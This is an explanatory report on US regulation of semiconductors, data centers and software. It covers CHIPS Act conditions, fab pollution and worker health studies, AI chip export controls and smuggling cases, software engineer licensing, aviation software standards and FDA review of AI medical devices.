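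The exemption does not affect air, water, waste or state permits, and it does not apply when a project needs a NEPA review for some other reason. The second limit probably explains why Micron went through the full process. Its $6.44 billion award is far below 10% of the $150 billion it may spend at all its sites, but filling the wetlands required a federal permit, which can also trigger a review. New projects could no longer qualify under the first condition after 2024. The other two remain, and NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*, updated in September 2026, says that the CHIPS office works out with each applicant whether the exemption applies.

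CHIPS money comes with conditions beyond environmental ones. For ten years, a recipient may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China or a few other countries, and the government can demand its money back if the recipient does so. Recipients cannot use the grants to buy back their own shares, and they must pay construction workers the locally prevailing wage. The Biden administration also asked companies receiving more than $150 million to plan for workers' childcare and to share unexpectedly high profits. The government pays in installments as a company reaches agreed milestones.

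These conditions are contract terms, so a later administration can renegotiate many of them. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid grants into a stake of about 10% in the company and dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms on money it had already paid. Companies can also avoid the grant conditions by relying on a separate tax credit, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025. The credit still restricts expansion in China and covers only projects that start construction by the end of 2026.

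### Poisoned wells and miscarriages

Many of these rules followed pollution in Silicon Valley. In late 1981, officials learned that solvents from an underground tank at a Fairchild Semiconductor plant in San Jose had reached a drinking-water well. They soon found leaks at other electronics plants, and California, then Congress, passed laws on underground tanks. Santa Clara County now has 23 sites on the federal Superfund list, which covers the worst hazardous waste problems. That is more than any other US county, and most of the sites are linked to electronics companies.

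It is less certain that the Fairchild leak made anyone ill. State researchers found roughly twice as many miscarriages and three times as many birth defects among pregnancies in the neighborhood served by the well as in a similar area nearby. But a follow-up found no such excess in a second neighborhood that had probably received at least as much solvent.

The evidence about women who worked in fabs is stronger. Between 1986 and 1996, three research teams studied miscarriages among them:

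- A University of Massachusetts team studied a Digital Equipment Corporation plant. Miscarriages ended 39% of pregnancies among women in one production area and 31% in another, compared with 18% among unexposed women. Each production group had fewer than 20 pregnancies.
- A University of California, Davis, team studied 14 companies with funding from the industry's trade association. Its review of past pregnancies found miscarriage rates of 15.0% among fab workers and 10.4% among other employees. After adjustment, the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the risk was higher among women exposed to ethylene-based glycol ethers.
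- A Johns Hopkins University team studied about 1,150 pregnancies among IBM employees and employees' wives, with funding from IBM. Women with the highest likely exposure to these solvents had 2.8 times the miscarriage risk of unexposed women, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 5.6.

All three studies relied partly on women's memories and on rough estimates of exposure. Still, they covered different factories, two had industry funding, and the same solvents had already caused reproductive damage in animals. Together, this is good evidence that the chemicals caused miscarriages.

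American chipmakers largely stopped using those glycol ethers in the 1990s. OSHA proposed in 1993 to cut the legal limit for one of them, 2-ethoxyethanol, from 200 parts per million to 0.5. It withdrew the proposal in 2003, saying hardly anyone still used the chemicals, and the old limit remains. In South Korea the problem may have lasted longer. Researchers there found in national insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 that women in their twenties in the microelectronics industry had about one and a half times the miscarriage rate of women without jobs. The claims did not show which chemicals the women had handled.

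### Cancer at IBM and Samsung

Cancer is harder to study because it can appear decades after exposure, and fabs change their chemicals every few years. In the best-known American lawsuit, two former IBM employees with cancer, Alida Hernandez and James Moore, accused the company of concealing that chemicals at its San Jose disk-drive plant were poisoning them. They had to prove concealment because workers' compensation law normally prevents employees from suing their employer over an injury. A jury found for IBM in February 2004, and the company later settled about 50 similar California cases on undisclosed terms.

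The judge had kept the jury from seeing a study by Richard Clapp, a Boston University epidemiologist who had analyzed IBM's records of employee deaths for the plaintiffs. Clapp published the study, which covered nearly 32,000 deaths, in 2006. It found that several cancers, including brain and kidney cancer, accounted for a larger share of deaths among manufacturing workers than expected. This method cannot show that workers were more likely to die of cancer, because a cancer's share of deaths also rises when fewer people die of other causes.

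Studies of whole workforces were more favorable to the industry. One, funded by IBM, tracked about 127,000 employees at three sites, and another, funded by the trade association, tracked about 100,000 semiconductor workers. Both found fewer cancer deaths than in the general population. But employed people are healthier than average to begin with, and many of these workers were still young. The results are evidence against a large overall increase in cancer, but much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare cancer in one job.

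In South Korea the dispute began with Hwang Yu-mi, who started work at a Samsung chip plant in 2003 and died of leukemia in 2007, aged 22. A woman who had worked beside her also died of leukemia. In 2011 a Seoul court ruled that both deaths were work-related, and an appeals court agreed in 2014. In 2017, in the case of a Samsung display worker with multiple sclerosis, the country's Supreme Court held that workers should not automatically be denied compensation for lack of conclusive scientific proof, especially when the employer or the government had failed to provide information about the workplace.

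Samsung apologized in November 2018 for failing to manage health risks properly. It agreed to pay up to 150 million won each, then about $133,000, to people who had worked on its chip and display lines since 1984 and developed certain diseases. They did not have to prove that their work had caused the disease. Six months later a Korean government agency published a study of about 200,000 current and former workers at six chip companies. Women in the industry were 1.7 times as likely to die of leukemia as women in general, and 2.3 times as likely as other female workers. The agency thought working conditions had probably contributed but could not identify a particular chemical.

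### No approval for the chip itself

A company does not need government approval for a chip's design before selling the chip. Nvidia can finish a new AI processor, have TSMC manufacture it and sell it to an American data center without showing any regulator that it is safe. Export controls limit who may buy advanced chips, but they do not involve testing the design. The Federal Communications Commission regulates radio interference from finished electronic equipment. Regulators may also examine a chip as part of a larger product, such as an aircraft's flight controls.

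In January 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws that could let a malicious program read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. The flaws affected most processors Intel had sold in the previous two decades. No agency had reviewed the designs, and none ordered a recall. Chip and software companies issued updates, some of which slowed computers.

### Data centers

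A data center uses far fewer dangerous chemicals than a fab, so it needs fewer permits. The first is usually permission to use the land. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center for Oracle and OpenAI. The developer sued, and the township settled and let the project proceed.

The state then had to approve the site's air pollution and the loss of about 9 acres of wetland, which it did in January 2026. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that a waiver had let the developer start installing 15 diesel backup generators three months earlier. The site should emit about 35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a tenth of what the EPA lists for Micron's first two fabs.

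Air pollution becomes a bigger problem when a data center generates its own power. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began running gas turbines without air permits at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs the following spring. Local officials said portable turbines did not need a permit if they stayed in one place for less than a year, which the lawyers disputed. In July 2025, after xAI had trained AI models for about a year on power from unpermitted turbines, the county health department gave the company a permit for 15 turbines.

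The dispute then moved to Mississippi, where xAI installed dozens of turbines for a second data center, Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens enforce the law. The federal Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, but a judge refused, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). xAI's own request to end the case also failed, Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reported. Neither ruling decided whether the turbines are illegal.

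Voters have begun to set their own rules. On November 3, 2026, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents campaigned on electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

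## How do export controls govern chips and the machines that make them?

The permits that Micron and xAI needed protect the people and wetlands around a site. Export controls cover chips and the machines, software and knowledge used to make them. Anyone who wants to send these to certain countries or companies must first get a license from the US government. Companies that ignored the rules have paid penalties of up to $300 million, and smugglers can go to prison for up to 20 years.

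### Who needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most American exports need no license. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

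BIS gives each sensitive item a five-character code on its Commerce Control List. The most powerful AI chips are classified as 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Codes for chipmaking machines begin with 3B, and codes for technical know-how with 3E. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item's code and the destination's country group. China belongs to group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, so exporting a 3A090 chip there requires a license.

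Some buyers face extra restrictions wherever they are. The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and other organizations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020. Suppliers generally need a license to sell even ordinary American goods to listed organizations, but a listing is not a complete ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS reportedly approved more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. A listing also covers only the companies it names. When Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, BIS did not list Honor, so Honor could again buy American technology.

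BIS decides license applications with other departments, under a policy set in advance for each type of export. An application has a real chance of approval under "case-by-case" review. It will normally fail under a "presumption of denial", though BIS can still approve it.

#### Goods made abroad

American law can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies the EAR to certain foreign-made goods if they were made with listed American technology or software, or in a plant whose key equipment was made with such technology. Almost every advanced fab uses American machines and design software, so the rule covers most of the world's advanced chips. BIS extended it to chips made for Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. BIS then extended the rule to AI chips in 2022 and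 to more chipmaking machines in 2024.

#### People and knowledge

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For this to happen, someone has to release the technology itself, such as source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. BIS also exempted much of the technology behind AI chips from deemed-export licensing, so a chip designer does not automatically need a license for each Chinese engineer on its American staff.

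Since October 2022, US citizens and residents have also needed a license to help certain advanced Chinese fabs make chips, even if no American goods are involved.

#### Letters to a single company

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company, without publishing anything, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. On August 26, 2022, Nvidia received one covering exports of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, effective immediately, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The legal ground was an unacceptable risk that the chips would be put to military use. BIS rarely used such letters at the time, according to Lowenstein's *Trade Matters Newsletter September 2022* (2022).

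Exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment have since received these letters fairly regularly, often before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The public rule containing Nvidia's restriction came six weeks after the company's letter. In October 2023 BIS again made new chip rules apply to Nvidia immediately, although the rest of the industry had 30 days (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023)). In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same kind of letter for two of Anthropic's AI models.

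### How powerful is too powerful?

BIS needs a number to separate controlled AI chips from ordinary ones. Since 2023 it has used total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can calculate from a chip's published specifications:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to represent each number. AI developers often use short numbers because a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so both give a TPP of about 15,800. The calculation uses the chip's ordinary speed, not the doubled figure Nvidia also advertises for data with many zeros.

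A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Without it, a manufacturer could sell several small chips that each stay under the TPP limit but work together like one large chip.

The 2023 rule put chips into two controlled tiers:

- The upper tier covers a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
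- The lower tier covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |

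The H20 falls 32 TPP points short of the lower tier, and its density is slightly too low for the alternative test. Nvidia designed it to miss both by disabling much of the H100's computing power. The H20's memory is faster than the standard H100's, at about 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was much better at answering users' requests than you would expect from its TPP.

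Nvidia had earlier modified chips to fall outside the October 2022 test, which applied only to chips that combined high performance with connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the connections to 400 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

### Tightening, 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rules, aimed mainly at China, restricted AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS described the concern as military, pointing to China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

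That 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also required licenses for many more countries and for companies with a parent in China, wherever they operate. BIS wanted to stop Chinese cloud companies from training models on restricted chips in data centers abroad. BIS also told fabs to assume that a chip probably needs a license if a Chinese customer orders it and it has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

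In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) counted four more far-reaching updates in the final months of the Biden administration. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to an AI processor, and added 140 organizations to the Entity List.

Huawei got around the ban on it by using other design companies to order chips from TSMC for its AI processors. One of the January 2025 rules addresses this by requiring fabs to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless, for example, the government has approved the designer or an approved packaging company confirms that the chip is small enough. In April 2026, BIS (2026) moved a deadline under this rule to December 31, giving designers more time to apply for approval.

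The most ambitious rule that month was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have put every country into one of three tiers. Eighteen close partners could have bought AI chips freely, most other countries would have faced limits on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea would normally have been refused. The rule also created an export control on the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations.

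Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. BIS never enforced the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving exporters unsure which parts still applied.

### Paying to sell to China

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, because of the chip's memory speed and connections rather than its TPP. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. By August the administration had reversed course and licensed the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, in return for 15% of the proceeds.

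The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal problems with this deal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act bars BIS from charging fees for licenses. The money involved turned out to be small. Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

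President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 and faster memory. This time the government would take 25%, which it collects through a tariff when the chips, most of them made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China. The arrangement looks designed to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

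BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not qualify, since a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

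Applicants must meet several conditions:

- Sales to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number of the same chip sold for use in the United States.
- Exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

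The rule took effect the day it was published, and BIS did not ask for comments first. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public. The exemption lets BIS act before buyers can stockpile, but it also lets a president use a national security rule as leverage in negotiations within weeks.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them over the internet from a data center in Malaysia, for example, because BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, regulates the chips in the data center instead. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with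 headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A data center also needs a license if it takes on such customers later.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, so a company cannot stay below the limit by spreading its chips across several buildings. Operators that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat.

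The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule narrows the ways some foreign chip designers can overcome the presumption about chips made at TSMC and other fabs, and it finally deletes most of the diffusion rule.

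Some of this was already law. BIS had required licenses for chips going to Chinese companies' foreign operations since 2023. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance in which the agency repeated this requirement. But Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about older rental arrangements contestable, so companies that rented chips to Chinese customers before November may dispute whether they broke the law. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

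### Machines from the Netherlands and Japan

China could escape the chip controls by making equally good chips itself, so the United States also tries to keep it from getting the machines needed to make them. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA dominate the equipment market for several steps of chipmaking, but the best lithography machines, which project patterns onto chips, come from the Dutch company ASML, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. The American rules would achieve much less if ASML and the Japanese companies could sell freely to China.

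The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features, to China since 2019. In September 2023 the government began requiring export licenses for the more advanced of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. It added two more models in 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in 2025. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing material and etching. Neither country's rules name China, but both make it easier to export to allies.

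In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment from other countries. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions for countries whose controls are similar to the American ones, such as Japan and the Netherlands. The exemptions gave allies a reason to write their own rules, since otherwise the United States would decide what their companies could sell.

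Chinese chipmakers could still buy a lot of American equipment despite the controls. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, and were $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many machines can make both older chips, which remain legal to produce, and advanced ones. Fabs can also use deep ultraviolet machines to print a fine pattern in several passes, though this costs more and tends to produce more faulty chips.

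### Retaliation and investment

China has responded with its own export controls. It began licensing exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023. In December 2024, the day after the new American rules came out, it banned their sale to the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth elements and the magnets made from them.

China's own export controls won concessions from the United States. In May 2025 the United States told makers of chip design software that they needed licenses to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports. That September, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which would have closed much of the loophole for unlisted subsidiaries. China responded in October with rare earth rules that, like the American foreign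 direct product rule, applied to some goods made in other countries. The two governments then agreed to a truce, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the ownership rule in November.

Chinese regulators have also targeted individual companies. In 2023 they barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips. In September 2025 they said Nvidia had broken the conditions of a 2020 merger approval, which included letting Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. American export controls make it hard for Nvidia to keep that promise.

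Critics say the controls push China to develop its own chips faster. They are probably partly right, since a protected market helps Huawei. But in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, China had already set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip industry.

A U.S. Treasury Department rule in force since January 2025 also bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. For AI, the ban covers companies developing a model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or one meant for military or surveillance purposes. Investors must report deals involving some smaller models. Congress gave the program a firmer legal basis in December 2025.

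### Penalties and smuggling

Three American companies have paid especially large penalties for selling to listed Chinese buyers:

- Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in April 2023 for selling Huawei about 7.4 million hard drives, worth $1.1 billion. It made the drives abroad, but BIS said that they fell under the foreign direct product rule. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei.
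- Cadence, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling to a Chinese military university that works on supercomputers and nuclear research. Its criminal and civil penalties added up to about $213 million, but the agencies gave it credit for some of the overlap and it paid about $140 million.
- Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026. It had sent machines for implanting ions in silicon to SMIC by way of its South Korean subsidiary.

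The government can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. Seagate's penalty was much less than that, though BIS said it was more than double the company's estimated profit on the drives. Many of the rules apply only if a company knew where its goods were going or had good reason to suspect it, so an honest supplier deceived by a careful smuggler may not be liable.

Prosecutors have also charged people with smuggling chips. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Trump announced the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast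 Asia. They alleged the group set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

Other cases have moved slowly. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled an investigation involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. The available estimates measure different things:

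| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security, 2025 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000 | Reported cases, plus assumptions about how many went unnoticed |
| *Financial Times*, July 2025 | At least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in three months | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews |
| SemiAnalysis, reported by AIAIAI.FYI | Chips that need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power | The firm's own data |

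An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. The real number could be lower, because newer chips use more power. Even so, all three estimates suggest much more smuggling than the court cases show.

### Bills in Congress

BIS can change most of these controls at its own discretion, so some members of Congress want to put them into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures to the annual defense bill, and China called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The best known, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set standards for security features in exported chips, which could include a way to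 check a chip's location. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills to the defense package, removing the last obstacle among congressional leaders. The measures are not yet law, but they have a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators can still remove provisions, as they did in 2025 with one in the Senate's version of the defense bill that would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips.

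### Controls on the buyer

An American company can buy 100,000 advanced Blackwell chips for a data center in the United States without a license. It can train any model it likes on them without telling BIS what the model will do or how the company will test it. BIS would normally refuse to license the export of the same chips to a Chinese company, even if the buyer planned to use them for cancer research and had excellent safety procedures.

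The laboratory test for H200 exports resembles the product testing that regulators require for drugs and aircraft, but its purpose is to check that a chip is no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory does not examine any model that the buyer might train.

The controls address safety indirectly. BIS justified its November rule partly by the danger that advanced AI could help create weapons of mass destruction or support cyberattacks, and a country with fewer chips will probably find it harder to build such systems. But an American developer could build a model with the same abilities without a license from BIS. The diffusion rule's control on model weights would not have changed that, because it applied only when a company sent the weights abroad or shared them with foreigners. The November rule removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

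## Does writing software need a license or an approval?

In the United States, almost nobody needs a license to write software, and most programs go on sale without a regulator reviewing them. Regulators do examine software that flies aircraft or reads mammograms, because aircraft and medical devices need approval whether or not they contain software. The European Union is extending some product rules to nearly all software.

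### Four occupations

| Occupation | Usual training | Exams | Work that requires the license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineer | Accredited degree, then about four years of work | Two national exams | Signing and sealing plans for bridges and many buildings |
| Pharmacist | Doctor of Pharmacy degree with supervised practice | A national exam and, in most states, a law exam | Dispensing prescription drugs |
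| Airline pilot | Generally 1,500 hours of flight time | Written and flight tests | Flying airline passengers |
| Software engineer | None required | None required | None, in nearly all jobs |

A civil engineer who seals a drawing takes personal responsibility for it, and a state board can revoke the engineer's license for incompetent work. But most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, which is why many of the people who design cars, aircraft and chips have no license. A programmer at an AI company would usually qualify for the same exemption.

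Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers, NSPE (2018). Applicants could qualify on experience alone until 2006, when Texas began requiring them to pass an exam in another branch of engineering. NSPE, the Texas board and two computing and engineering groups campaigned for a software engineering exam. NCEES, which runs the national engineering exams, agreed to develop one after ten licensing boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*.

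The software engineering licensing exam began in 2013, and 81 people took it in its first five sittings. Only 19 registered for the sixth, in April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it decided to end this one after April 2019. According to IEEE-USA InSight, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general exam on engineering fundamentals, which many competent programmers had never studied. Programmers who had studied them could take the computer engineering exam instead, which covers some software and is still available. The bigger reason for the low turnout was probably that hardly any employer or law required the license.

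Computer scientists also disagreed about whether licensing would help. The Association for Computing Machinery, their main American professional society, opposed it in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and would do little to make software more reliable.

Some places restrict the title "engineer" even where writing software doesn't require a license. Canadian provinces have generally reserved the title for license holders. Alberta's regulator took a software company, Jobber, to court over it and lost in 2023. The province then changed its law to let software engineers use the title. Oregon's state board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he called himself an engineer while criticizing traffic light timing. He had an engineering degree from Sweden but no Oregon license. A federal judge ruled in 2018 that the state's restriction on the title violated his freedom of speech.

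### Code that flies an aircraft

The FAA does not license the people who write flight software. It examines their work when it certifies the aircraft, and manufacturers usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which the nonprofit RTCA published in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way to show that software meets the safety rules. The manufacturer works out what would happen if a piece of software failed, and the answer determines how many objectives its developers must meet:

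| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Each decision, with every outcome |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | Each statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
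| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At Level A, developers must trace every requirement down to the code that carries it out, and trace the code back to a requirement. For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone other than the author has to do the checking. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose that panels on the wing should rise after landing if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or automatic mode is on. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

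| Test | On the ground | Lever pulled | Automatic mode | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so comparing them isolates the effect of that condition. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the effect of the lever in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the effect of automatic mode.

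This work shows that the code meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are safe. MCAS, the software behind the 737 MAX crashes, did what Boeing had specified. The method also suits large neural networks badly, because their behavior comes from billions of learned weights and nobody can trace a weight back to a requirement.

### Code that reads a scan

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted several kinds of health software, including some programs that advise doctors and let them check the reasons for the advice. Because the rules depend on intended use, a language model may need FDA authorization as part of a diagnostic product but not as a general chatbot.

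By September 2026 the FDA's list contained 1,614 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. They reached the market in three ways:

- 1,553 received 510(k) clearance, for which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.
- 40 used the De Novo process, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.
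- 21 went through premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

So 96% took the easiest of the three routes. They still needed the FDA's permission, but 510(k) clearance does not require a company to test its device prospectively on people, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out. The company can also cite an older device that had little clinical testing.

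In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and found registered trials for 34. Only three of those trials mainly measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to live normally. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that weren't linked there. Accuracy may be all a doctor needs to know about a program that measures the size of a heart chamber, but it is weaker evidence for a program that looks for cancer, since finding more tumors does not always help patients live longer.

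They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a program used in many American hospitals that missed 67% of patients with sepsis and set off alerts for 18% of all patients admitted. The FDA had never cleared the model, so its failure is better evidence about software that escapes review than about the quality of the review.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one, but much of that gap disappeared when they accounted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and both estimates were very uncertain. Whether a device combined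 software with hardware mattered more than whether it had a clinical study.

On April 1, 2026, the FDA refused a petition to let some companies skip 510(k) review for new products if they already had a similar one cleared. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, had supported the petition. In its refusal, the agency said that over several years it had put on hold every application in one category of image-reading software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the applicants had won clearance before, according to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. This is good evidence that the reviews catch weak testing, though they rarely require proof that patients do better. The agency suggested that companies instead ask it to agree to specified future changes in advance, so that those updates don't each need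 a new clearance.

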